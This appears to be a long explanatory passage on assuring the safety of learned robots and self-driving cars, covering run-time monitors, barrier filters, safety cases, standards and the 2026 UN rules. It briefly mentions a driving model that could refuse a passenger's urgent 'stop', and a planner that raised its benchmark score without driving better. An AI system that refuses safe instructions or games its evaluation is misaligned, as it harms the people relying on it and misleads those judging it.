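A run-time monitor is a separate component that checks the system during operation and can override or stop it. Its job is similar to that of the trained specialist who sits behind the wheel when Waymo tests its cars on freeways and takes over if the software makes a mistake. If a simple monitor could reliably catch a neural network's mistakes, nobody would have to prove the network itself safe.

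Monitors are good at catching dangerous actions when they have accurate information about the surroundings. They are much weaker against perception errors, because many of them get that information from the same learned perception as the system they check.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The classic design, Simplex, dates from the 1990s. An unverified controller, which may be a neural network, runs the machine most of the time. A monitor checks the machine's state, and if the state gets too close to danger, a switch gives control to a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified.

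The argument for safety depends on a set of recoverable states, from which the fallback can always keep the machine safe. Engineers have to prove something about each part:

- Fallback: starting from any recoverable state, it never lets the machine reach an unsafe one.
- Monitor: whenever it leaves the unverified controller in charge, the machine will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever that controller does.
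- Switch: it acts within the time allowed, and the unverified controller can't prevent it, for example by crashing or by using up the processor.

None of this requires the unverified controller to be any good.

The warehouse robot in Or's example shows how the timing works. Or gives its stopping distance as

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + margin

where v is the speed (1.2 m/s), τ the response time (0.25 s), a the braking (1.6 m/s²) and the margin 0.2 metres. That comes to 0.95 metres, but a monitor that waits until exactly 0.95 metres of clear space remain may act too late. If it checks ten times a second, and the robot could speed up to 1.3 m/s between checks, the monitor has to switch at about 1.18 metres.

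### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A full handover is a drastic response to an arm that is about to pass slightly too close to a glass. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a number, h, that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary of the unsafe ones. For the arm, h could be the distance from the gripper to the glass, minus a 5 cm margin. A filter allows an action only if

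dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The arm may approach quickly while it is far away, but the permitted speed shrinks to zero at the boundary. If h starts positive and always obeys this condition, it stays at or above h(0)·e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

Many actions may satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to what the policy proposed, by solving

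minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose α is 2 per second and the gripper is 20 cm from the glass, so h is 15 cm. The gripper may approach at up to 30 cm a second. If the policy proposes moving at 50 cm a second towards the glass and 20 cm a second sideways, the filter cuts the approach speed to 30 cm a second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

### Barriers on a VLA's action chunks

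*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts such a filter behind a VLA. In its system, AEGIS, a vision-language model identifies the obstacle most likely to be in the robot's way. A detector then finds it in the camera image, and the system uses depth readings to compute an ellipsoid that should enclose it. The filter keeps a second ellipsoid, around the gripper, apart from the first.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the protection to the wrist and forearm and follows the obstacle as it moves. The VLA, π0.5, predicts actions in chunks of ten. The filter checks each action just before the arm carries it out, using the arm's measured position, and a tracker updates the obstacle's position every quarter of a second. The filter can therefore respond to new information during a chunk, even though the policy can't.

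In simulations where the obstacle either stayed still or moved in one of five ways, the filter cut the share of runs with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%. The share in which the robot finished its task without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. These figures count any disturbance of the obstacle by more than a millimetre as a collision. If only recorded contact is counted, the share of runs with a collision fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. On a small real arm, contact occurred in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

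Other designs apply the barrier to the whole chunk. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrects a complete chunk before the robot starts it, which suits movements that belong together but doesn't protect the robot if the obstacle moves partway through. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) corrects the chunk while the policy is still generating it. The method predicts where the partly refined actions would take the arm and steers them away from obstacles, and the remaining refinement adapts to the change.

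The table shows results on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with stationary obstacles that Hu and colleagues created.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without a filter | 16.6% | 60.0% |
| AEGIS | 69.3% | 64.9% |
| Agarwal's filter | 73.0% | 60.3% |
| English and colleagues' guidance | 82.8% | 81.6% |

Agarwal tested the first three under the same conditions. The last row comes from a separate study, so part of its lead may be due to a different setup. In Hu and colleagues' own tests, AEGIS avoided collisions in 77.9% of runs when the gripper could move but not turn, and in 68.9% when it could do both.

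Methods described as barriers in this literature don't always prevent unsafe actions. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution*, use barrier-style mathematics to make each action chunk continue smoothly from the last. The method doesn't check for obstacles, and they say it does not provide the formal guarantee of a control barrier function.

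### Why collisions remain

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if their system has identified it correctly and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception, which sometimes picked the wrong obstacle, put it in the wrong place or made it too small. They also mention the unguarded parts of the arm as a cause.

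Agarwal's results suggest that better perception would solve only part of the problem. In one test, the obstacle moved 30 cm and then stopped.

| Information available to the filter | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Obstacle's position at the start only | 30.3% |
| Position tracked by camera | 22.4% |
| Exact shape and motion | 18.4% |

Even with perfect information, nearly one run in five ended in a collision. The filter doesn't protect the elbow or upper arm, only approximates how the forearm will move, and ignores the obstacle's speed between updates. When no action satisfies every constraint, the software carries out the policy's original action, whereas a Simplex design would switch to a verified fallback. Agarwal doesn't report how many collisions each weakness caused, and presents the reduction as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

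The filter's setting also leaves little time to correct a mistake. Both systems set α to 10, so an arm approaching the boundary at 50 cm a second doesn't have to slow down until it is 5 cm away, a distance it would cover in a tenth of a second at that speed.

Avoiding an obstacle can also stop the robot from finishing its job. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the robot avoided the obstacle but failed the task in 1.5% of runs without a filter and 21.9% of runs with one that guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm. Hu and colleagues saw one cause of such failures, a distribution shift created by the filter. Their filter sometimes pushed the arm to heights that were rare in the policy's training data, where the policy behaved erratically.

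### A safe following distance and a wrong measurement

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for self-driving cars that the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. A monitor can use its rule for following another car, which gives the minimum safe gap as

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the following car's speed and w is the lead car's. During the response time ρ, the following car might accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the lead car brakes at no more than B.

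Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the lead car starts braking at 8 m/s². The following car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 metres before it starts braking and 55.1 metres while it brakes. The lead car stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

Now suppose the true gap is 38 metres and perception overstates it by 10%. The monitor receives a reading of 41.8 metres and lets the car continue, although the gap is unsafe. If the worst case happens, the car hits the one in front at about 16 km/h.

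An error in speed can have the same effect. If perception puts the lead car's speed at 22 m/s instead of 20, the calculated safe gap falls to 35.1 metres, so the monitor accepts a 38-metre gap even when the measured gap is correct.

Engineers can allow for errors of known size. If perception never overstates the gap by more than 10%, and the speed readings are correct, the monitor can require a reading of at least 44.4 metres. But if perception misses the lead car, the monitor has no gap to check.

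Bloomfield and Rushby's central objection to RSS and similar monitors is that they rely on the same model of the surroundings as the driving software. Engineers may be able to verify that such a monitor applies its rules correctly, but if the model doesn't contain a pedestrian, the driving software plans a path through her and the monitor approves it.

Robot arms have the same problem. In 6 of 624 simulated runs, the vision-language model in Agarwal's system gave the obstacle a plausible but wrong name, and the filter then protected a different object. The overall collision rate was the same as when the system received the correct name, so the fault could not be detected from that rate alone.

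### Giving the monitor its own sensors

Factories have a well-established way to avoid this problem. In speed and separation monitoring, a safety-rated sensor, often a laser scanner, measures how close people are, and the robot slows or stops if anyone gets too near. The required distance covers how far the person and the robot move before the robot stops, plus allowances for reach and measurement error.

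Suppose a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot arm moving at 0.5 m/s are heading toward each other. If the system takes 0.1 seconds to respond and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop, the person covers 64 cm and the arm about 13 cm. The robot must therefore start responding when they are at least 77 cm apart, plus the allowances.

Anything that enters the zone triggers the response, so the scanner doesn't have to recognise a person. This works well on a factory floor that people can keep clear. In a kitchen, a robot that stopped whenever something came within a metre couldn't do any work.

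Bloomfield and Rushby give the similar example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace. Conventional navigation can establish where the aircraft is, and conventional guidance can turn it back. The check uses no learned component, so engineers can assure it by established methods.

A city street has no such simple boundary. A car can have a separate emergency-braking system with its own radar, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that forward collisions are only one kind of accident. They cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions and not at all with side-on collisions at junctions. They also note that the driving software must avoid manoeuvres that are safe but would trigger the emergency system. Developers may switch one system off to avoid conflicts between the two, as Uber did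 with the Volvo's own emergency braking in Tempe.

The monitor could also use a second learned perception system with different sensors or training data. Suppose the driving software and the monitor each fail on one hazard in 10,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail on one hazard in 100 million. But if the monitor fails on 1% of the hazards that the driving software fails on, both fail on one hazard in a million, which is 100 times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to show that failures are fully independent, and some scenes are hard for every system. Their example is a pedestrian thrown under the wheels, as happened with a Cruise robotaxi.

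They nevertheless see a use for imperfect monitors that act before a simple backup has to. Suppose the driving software identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A conventional backup would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A second learned system, acting as the monitor, could change lanes earlier, "just in case". The safety assurance depends on the backup, and the learned monitor makes the backup's harsh interventions rare. This approach still needs a backup that covers enough hazards, and nobody has one for city driving.

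### Detecting when perception is unreliable

An out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. Researchers often set such a detector to catch 95% of unfamiliar images and report what share of ordinary images it flags by mistake. If that share were 5%, a car processing ten ordinary images a second would get 1,800 false alarms an hour. Waiting for several alarms in a row before responding would reduce the number of false alarms the car acts on but delay its response to real ones.

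The detector would also miss one unfamiliar image in twenty, and those misses may come in runs, as in the ten-frame example. Perception may also be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. For example, it may easily detect a strangely painted lorry but miss a pedestrian in dark clothing on a familiar street.

A conformal shield uses conformal prediction to produce a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It allows an action only if that action is acceptable in every state in the set. If an aircraft might be at the left edge of the taxiway or in the middle, the shield forbids a left turn.

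Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, tested this with images from a simulated wheeled robot standing in for a taxiing aircraft. The conformal shield generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far than an ordinary shield, which treats perception's single best estimate as correct. But when they raised the required probability from 95% to 99% or 99.5%, the sets grew so large that often no action was acceptable for every possibility in a set. The robot is then "stuck" and the run ends, which by itself reduces the number of recorded failures. At 95%, the robot got stuck less often and completed more runs than with the ordinary shield.

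Their proof is for perfect perception. If the shield allows only actions with a risk of at most λ, and the machine never gets stuck, the chance of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

The strictest setting in the experiments was λ = 0.1. Over 30 steps, the formula guarantees only a failure chance of at most 96%. The actual chance may be far lower, but guaranteeing at most 1% with this formula would require a λ of about 0.0003. Scarbro and colleagues leave the equivalent guarantee for imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that they took the calibration images at random positions, while a robot under the shield's control would visit some positions more than others.

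### When stopping is dangerous

Many of these designs end by stopping the machine, which works for a warehouse robot. But a humanoid that loses motor power mid-step falls over, possibly onto someone. Its fallback has to keep it balanced, so the fallback is a fairly complex controller that engineers would also have to verify.

A car that stops in a freeway lane creates a hazard for the drivers behind. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop. Pulling onto the shoulder would be safer, but the car would have to detect the vehicles in the next lane and anything standing on the shoulder. It may be unable to do this if a perception failure triggered the fallback. The fallback stop that Yano and Azumi describe, for instance, has no second object detector.

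A collision monitor can also miss harm that involves no collision. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of reported incidents in San Francisco in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A rule against hot objects near children could make the robot freeze with the pan in its hand. The paper proposes implementing the rule as a larger clearance, 1 metre instead of 0.3, so that the robot can slow down, go round the child and put the pan somewhere safe. This works only if the robot recognises both the child and that the pan is hot.

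Many household harms are harder to express as distances. A robot may put a pan on a hot stove, but it must not put a soft toy there, so the monitor has to identify the object and detect whether the stove is hot. Measuring distance also can't distinguish rubbish from a letter that somebody wants to keep.

Language models can judge such cases, but they are slow. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes designs that combine a fast barrier filter for collisions with a slower loop that runs about once a second. In the slower loop, models monitor the task and translate instructions into formal rules. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels about half a metre between these checks.

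### Are separate guardrails necessary?

Kim, Chen and colleagues argue that robots built on large general-purpose models need safety components outside those models. They propose a monitoring layer and two gates. A decision gate rejects inappropriate plans, such as putting a hot pan on a wooden table, and an action gate corrects or blocks physically dangerous movements. No command should be able to reach the motors without passing through the gates.

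Their main reason is that training can make a model behave well most of the time but leaves nothing to stop a dangerous action when the training fails. Disasters are rare in training data, and safety requirements change after a robot goes into service. With separate components, engineers can test or replace one check without retraining the whole system. They argue that a single check isn't enough, because a collision filter can't detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a language model is too slow to prevent a collision.

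The opposing view is that safety belongs inside the model, since a robot that has learned to plan around people shouldn't need constant correction. The AEGIS and Agarwal experiments show that a filter can leave tasks unfinished when it changes actions without the policy's involvement. English, Zheng and Ewetz got better results with guidance during generation, which also supports this view, though their method still relies on an explicit rule about obstacles. Kim and colleagues accept that training improves typical behaviour but object to having no other protection.

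I think they are right that this is necessary, but that doesn't make it sufficient. The paper shows gaps in the alternatives, but it only illustrates its own design with hypothetical cases and doesn't test it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, also considers current assurance methods inadequate for these robots in open-ended settings, which supports the paper's view of the problem but not any particular solution.

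Bloomfield and Rushby's objection applies here as well. They also favour separate monitors, but they argue that a monitor that relies on learned perception can't provide strong assurance without a conventional backup. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's model and the model that checks it may share training data and make the same mistakes. They also warn that several strict checks can together leave the robot with no permitted action.

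How much protection a guardrail adds depends on how often it catches the cases the robot's own model gets wrong. To measure this, developers would have to collect cases the robot's model had already got wrong, such as a hot pan it mistook for a cold one, and count how many the guardrail also missed. A high score on ordinary test cases doesn't provide this measurement.

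## How is the evidence put together in a safety case, and what do the rules require?

A developer may have scores on recorded data, a proof about the controller, failure counts from a simulator and a record of how often a guardrail caught the main model's mistakes. None of these alone shows that a machine is safe enough to use. In a safety case, the developer explains what each piece of evidence supports and why the pieces together support the conclusion that the machine is safe enough.

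Open-loop evidence can be part of a safety case, but the developer also has to explain why results from recordings should hold once the machine drives itself. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules that require a safety case for self-driving vehicles but leave much of the choice of tests to manufacturers. Robots come under separate standards and laws.

### One claim about a delivery robot

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

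Suppose a company wants to claim that its delivery robot will not strike pedestrians within its ODD. The ODD covers the pavements of one town, in daylight and without snow or ice, at speeds up to 1.5 metres a second.

No amount of testing could support that claim, because a clean record never rules out a rare failure. "Strike" is also unclear, since people can walk into a parked robot. The company therefore replaces it with a testable claim that, within the ODD, the robot hits a pedestrian while moving in at most 3 of every million encounters. An encounter begins when a pedestrian comes within 3 metres of the robot's front. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) call this step "concretion" in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. It is one of the building blocks of Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing safety cases.

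The 3 metres come from the stopping distance. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to respond and brakes at 2 m/s², it travels about 1 metre and takes 1.05 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.7 metres in that time, so the robot has to start responding when they are at least 2.7 metres apart.

The company then divides the claim into sub-claims and attaches evidence to each. The robot also has a separate laser scanner that can stop it.

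| Part | Sub-claim | Main evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reports the pedestrian within 0.2 seconds, in all but 1 encounter in 10,000 | Labelled recordings, scored by the delay before each report | Open loop |
| Planning | Given a timely report, stops or goes round the person, in all but 1 encounter in a million | Simulation with pedestrians who react to the robot | Closed loop |
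| Control | Brakes as commanded on every surface in the ODD, in all but 1 encounter in a million | Braking tests on wet and dry paving with a full load | Closed loop |
| Interaction | When perception is late, the scanner still stops the robot 99 times in 100 | Tests of the whole robot with late reports | Closed loop |

Perception is late in 1 encounter in 10,000, and the scanner fails in 1 of every 100 of those, which gives one strike per million encounters. Planning and control may each add one more per million, for a total of three.

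That sum is valid only if the four sub-claims cover every way the robot could hit someone. In Assurance 2.0, this condition is a side claim, and a reason to doubt any part of the argument is a defeater. A good defeater here is that someone may step out of a doorway half a metre in front of the robot, well inside its stopping distance. The robot would hit them even if perception, planning and control all worked as specified. The company could answer this by slowing the robot beside doorways to 0.9 m/s, from which it can stop in just under half a metre.

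### When the evidence comes from recordings

Suppose a person steered the robot around town by remote control while the company recorded its sensor data. In 30,000 independent encounters, perception reported every pedestrian on time. The 3/n rule for records with no failures then supports a late-report rate of at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, but only for encounters like the recorded ones.

The top claim is about a robot that steers itself, but a human operator steered it during the recordings. Perhaps the operator kept to the middle of the pavement, while the planner sometimes drives close to buildings, where doorways hide people for longer. If 2% of the robot's encounters start from positions that are missing from the recordings, the recordings provide no evidence about those encounters, and perception could be late in all of them. The lowest overall rate of late perception the company can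 claim is then 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02, or about 2%, which is 200 times the rate it wanted to claim.

The case needs a further argument here. The company could collect new recordings while the planner drives and a supervisor walks alongside, much as Geng and colleagues calibrated their limits using the controller they later verified. Or it could prevent the planner from taking the robot anywhere the recordings don't cover. Either way, it has to recheck the argument after each planner update.

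Even with such an argument, recordings can't support the planning sub-claim, because recorded pedestrians don't react to the robot. To support a rate of 1 in a million, the company would need about 3 million simulated encounters without a strike, and evidence that the simulator is accurate enough. Braking tests already use the real robot on real ground, but the company has to show that the tests include worn tyres and the town's most slippery paving.

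The interaction sub-claim is the hardest to support. To show that the scanner fails in at most 1 in 100 late detections, the company needs about 300 late detections with no scanner failure. If late detections occur once in 10,000 encounters, collecting 300 takes about 3 million encounters. If no strikes occurred in those encounters, the company could show directly that the overall strike rate is at most 1 in a million, without dividing the claim into sub-claims.

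Dividing the claim saves testing only if the company can produce late detections deliberately, for instance by delaying perception's output. It then has to argue that these artificial late detections resemble real ones. Heavy rain, for example, could affect the camera and the scanner together, whereas an artificial delay leaves the scanner unaffected.

### AMLAS, SACE and system-theoretic hazard analysis

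Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for learned components, such as the robot's perception network. A developer starts with what the whole system needs from the network and turns that into requirements for the network's performance and training data. The developer then collects evidence at each stage, from gathering the data to installing the network.

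For the delivery robot, the requirement to report the pedestrian within 0.2 seconds becomes a limit on consecutive missed frames. The data requirements would list wheelchair users, people with prams and people half hidden by doorways. Chen and colleagues point out that AMLAS covers development better than operation and doesn't fully deal with models that keep learning in use. They also note that much of the work is manual.

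AMLAS takes the network's task as given. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), also from York, covers the earlier decisions about the machine in its surroundings. People using SACE define where the machine will operate, identify hazardous situations there and decide how it should behave in them. They also have to plan for the machine leaving its intended conditions, for example if it gets dark while a robot is halfway through a delivery.

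System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to find hazards that arise from interactions, including those in which no part is broken. Nancy Leveson developed it at MIT. As Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, explain, analysts model the controllers, motors, sensors, people and surroundings, then look for unsafe control actions and their possible causes. For the robot's brake command, these actions include:

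- Missing: the robot doesn't brake for a person in front of it.
- Harmful: it brakes sharply with someone walking just behind, who trips over it.
- Badly timed: it brakes after the stopping distance has run out.
- Too short: it releases the brake while the person is still there.

Suppose a child stands behind a signpost in front of the stopped robot. The tracker deletes objects that it hasn't detected for a second, so that the robot doesn't wait for people who have left. The planner drives on when the object list is empty. Both parts follow their specifications, but together they release the brake too soon. Each part could pass its own tests, but an analyst who asks why the brake might release early has a good chance of finding the problem.

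### What each vehicle standard covers

Four documents deal with different parts of the safety of self-driving vehicles.

| Document | Subject | Example of a problem it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | A processor fault stops the camera feed |
| ISO 21448 | A function that works as designed but isn't good enough, and foreseeable misuse | The camera can't pick out a pedestrian against a low sun |
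| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | The training images include too few pedestrians at dusk |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole autonomous product | Nothing connects the detection results to how the car behaves |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control). The three numbers determine how strict the development process must be. In the standard's table, a total of 10 gives the highest level, D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for quality management, which adds no special safety requirements.

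The controllability rating depends on how well a driver could prevent the harm, but a driverless car has no driver. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how reliably the car can switch to a fallback in time, and how easily other road users can predict what it will do. They also distinguish the fallback a car is designed to perform from the one it can achieve in a given place. For example, a car designed to pull onto the shoulder can't do so where the shoulder is blocked.

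ISO 21448 matters most for learned perception, because a network can miss a pedestrian without any fault in its hardware or code. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that developers often wrongly skip the ISO 21448 analysis for components with a QM label. Their example is software that decides when a driver may let go of the wheel. If it misjudges a road as suitable, the driver may let go where steering is still necessary. The software got a QM label under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible for the car, but when they applied ISO 21448, they found that the mistake could cause severe injuries. They assumed for the example that the risk exceeded the acceptable limit.

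ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for the data and for monitoring the model in use. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, UL 4600 covers the vehicle, its infrastructure and the company's processes, including its safety culture. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software reported no malfunction, so ISO 26262 would have covered little of what went wrong. The discarded tracking history falls under ISO 21448, and Uber's failure to check on its operators falls under UL 4600.

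### A car that takes instructions

A VLA that accepts spoken or written instructions has an added source of hazards, since a passenger might, for example, tell the car to overtake just before a bend. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a partial safety case for SimLingo, a camera-based driving model that follows instructions and describes what it is doing. It also provides reusable argument templates, called patterns, for similar systems.

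The usual hazard analysis considers only dangerous events. A car that refused every instruction would never carry out a dangerous one, but it would be useless. They therefore added "Safe Events" to the analysis, which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. One of their patterns supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts suitable ones. Both patterns divide the claim by situation, such as changing lanes, reversing or crossing a junction, because the same instruction can be safe in one place and dangerous in another.

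This makes the claims about instructions depend on perception. If SimLingo misses a cyclist, "turn right" looks safe and the car has no basis for rejecting it.

Yu and colleagues also give Safe Events no risk rating because they consider the instructions harmless. But failing to follow one can still cause harm. If a passenger sees a child running towards the road and shouts "stop", a refusal could be fatal.

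The patterns are a starting point. The top claim is that SimLingo is "sufficiently safe" in the CARLA simulator, but it includes no failure rate, so "sufficiently" can't be tested. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous or malicious instructions and inconsistent perception to future work.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two parallel texts on automated driving. They cover systems that can do all the driving within a stated ODD, including those that sometimes hand control back to a person.

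UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement. Regulations under this agreement bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the EU, Japan and South Korea among those that use such regulations. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether and how to put it into national law.

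Reports conflict about when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date about a month after the vote, which fits neither text. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the vote formally establishes a Global Technical Regulation, but the regulation has no legal force in a country until that country acts.

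A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, started a six-month period for objections to Regulation No. 185. The regulation enters into force and becomes binding when that period ends, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object. The report that this would take a month may come from confusing entry into force with the notice, which came five weeks after the vote.

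Manufacturers have four main duties:

- Safety management: they need an audited system for managing safety from design until the vehicles leave service.
- Safety case: they have to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".
- Testing: they have to use simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and show that their test environments are credible.
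- In-service monitoring: they have to track how the vehicles perform on the road and report significant safety events.

Vehicles also need a recorder that stores safety-relevant data. Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation* adds that the driving requirements cover critical situations and system failures as well as normal driving. In Europe, a 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already requires a safety management system and evidence that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk.

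A manufacturer may use open-loop scores on recordings as evidence, but they can't replace the required simulation, track tests and road trials. The manufacturer must also know where its simulator is inaccurate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that, under the draft Global Technical Regulation, authorities can judge whether a test environment is suitable and ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

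Monitoring checks the safety case after approval. Draft wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats a performance problem as reportable if it affects driving within the ODD and either presents an unreasonable risk or goes beyond expected variation. Waymo's repeated entries into closed freeway lanes would seem to qualify, although the United States isn't bound by the document.

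### Robots in factories, homes and streets

The delivery robot falls outside these rules. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that Regulation No. 185 covers passenger and goods vehicles and two classes of light four-wheeled vehicle. It also reports that UN expert groups have concluded only that delivery robots may need a category in future.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation, including its tools and the people nearby. The new edition describes the required safety functions in more detail and includes earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, such as how much force and pressure a person can tolerate in a collision. A VLA could plan an arm's movements in such an installation if separate safety functions limited the arm's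 speed and force and could stop it. The safety case would then depend much less on the VLA.

That approach works poorly for a humanoid, which may fall if a safety function cuts its power. In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Without a dedicated standard, the developer has to define a safe state, such as kneeling, and show that the robot can reach it from any point in a step.

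The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It also covers robots used outside factories, and a delivery robot would normally count as machinery. Where the risks require it, autonomous mobile machines need a function that lets a supervisor receive information from the machine and stop it remotely.

The regulation requires an independent body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A network that learns to detect people and stops the robot could qualify, while one that only chooses the robot's route might not. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the requirement covers a network that stops learning before the company sells the robot. Developers therefore have a reason to keep safety functions conventional, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend on technical grounds.

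### Confirmation bias

A company writes a safety case because it wants to put a product into service. It has chosen the conclusion in advance, so it may look mainly for supporting evidence.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. He blamed its poor quality partly on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

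Standard ways of laying out a safety case don't prevent this. Chen and colleagues note that Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way to diagram safety arguments, shows how claims and evidence connect but gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. Engineers sometimes draw the diagram to justify decisions they have already made. Yu and colleagues' procedure for SimLingo has a similar weakness. The analyst searches the system's documents for suitable evidence for each of the most detailed claims, but doesn't have to look for evidence against them.

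Bloomfield and Rushby respond by making that search part of their method, Assurance 2.0. Developers look for defeaters and either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This would help with the delivery robot, because asking where the planner goes that the operator didn't would reveal the gap in the recordings. But a team under pressure can write weak defeaters that are easy to refute. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the self-driving company Wayve, list confirmation bias among the problems that Assurance 2.0 hasn't yet solved in practice.

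Their own proposal divides the case by stage of development, then checks each stage under six headings, such as people, methods and environment. This should help teams overlook fewer topics. It does less to stop a team from judging its own evidence too generously on the topics it does consider. To guard against that, the company could set its pass marks before testing and pay outsiders to look for flaws in the case. The audits in the UN rules also involve outsiders, but they still depend heavily on data that the manufacturer collected.

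### Goals without test methods

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Critics can point out that two manufacturers may meet the same goal in very different ways.

The comparison with a competent and careful driver is difficult to apply because the result depends on the reaction time assumed for that driver. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 24 metres. A driver who brakes equally hard but takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 35 metres and hits the pedestrian. A self-driving car that also hits the pedestrian falls short of the quicker driver but may match the slower one. Draft guidance posted on GlobalAutoRegs would have manufacturers explain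 how they apply the comparison, and states that no single approach is presumed better.

Supporters of goal-based rules reply that developers would soon tune their systems to any fixed set of tests. The planner that doubled its nuPlan open-loop score without driving any differently shows how this can happen. Fixed tests also cover only a few of the situations in an ODD, and regulators would have to rewrite them as designs change. A safety case can address the particular weaknesses of a design, such as a VLA that follows a dangerous instruction.

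Countries can also add their own detail. China's representative said its national regulation would build on the global text with additional and more detailed provisions, according to a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The motoring federation FIA supports the UN rules but regards them as a beginning rather than "definitive validation" of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

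The two approaches can work together because a fixed test sets a minimum. If a car hits the dummy in a published braking test that a careful driver would pass, the authority has a clear reason to refuse approval, however persuasive the safety case. If the car stops in time, the manufacturer still has to show how the car behaves with a different pedestrian, in worse light, after its own planner has chosen how to approach.
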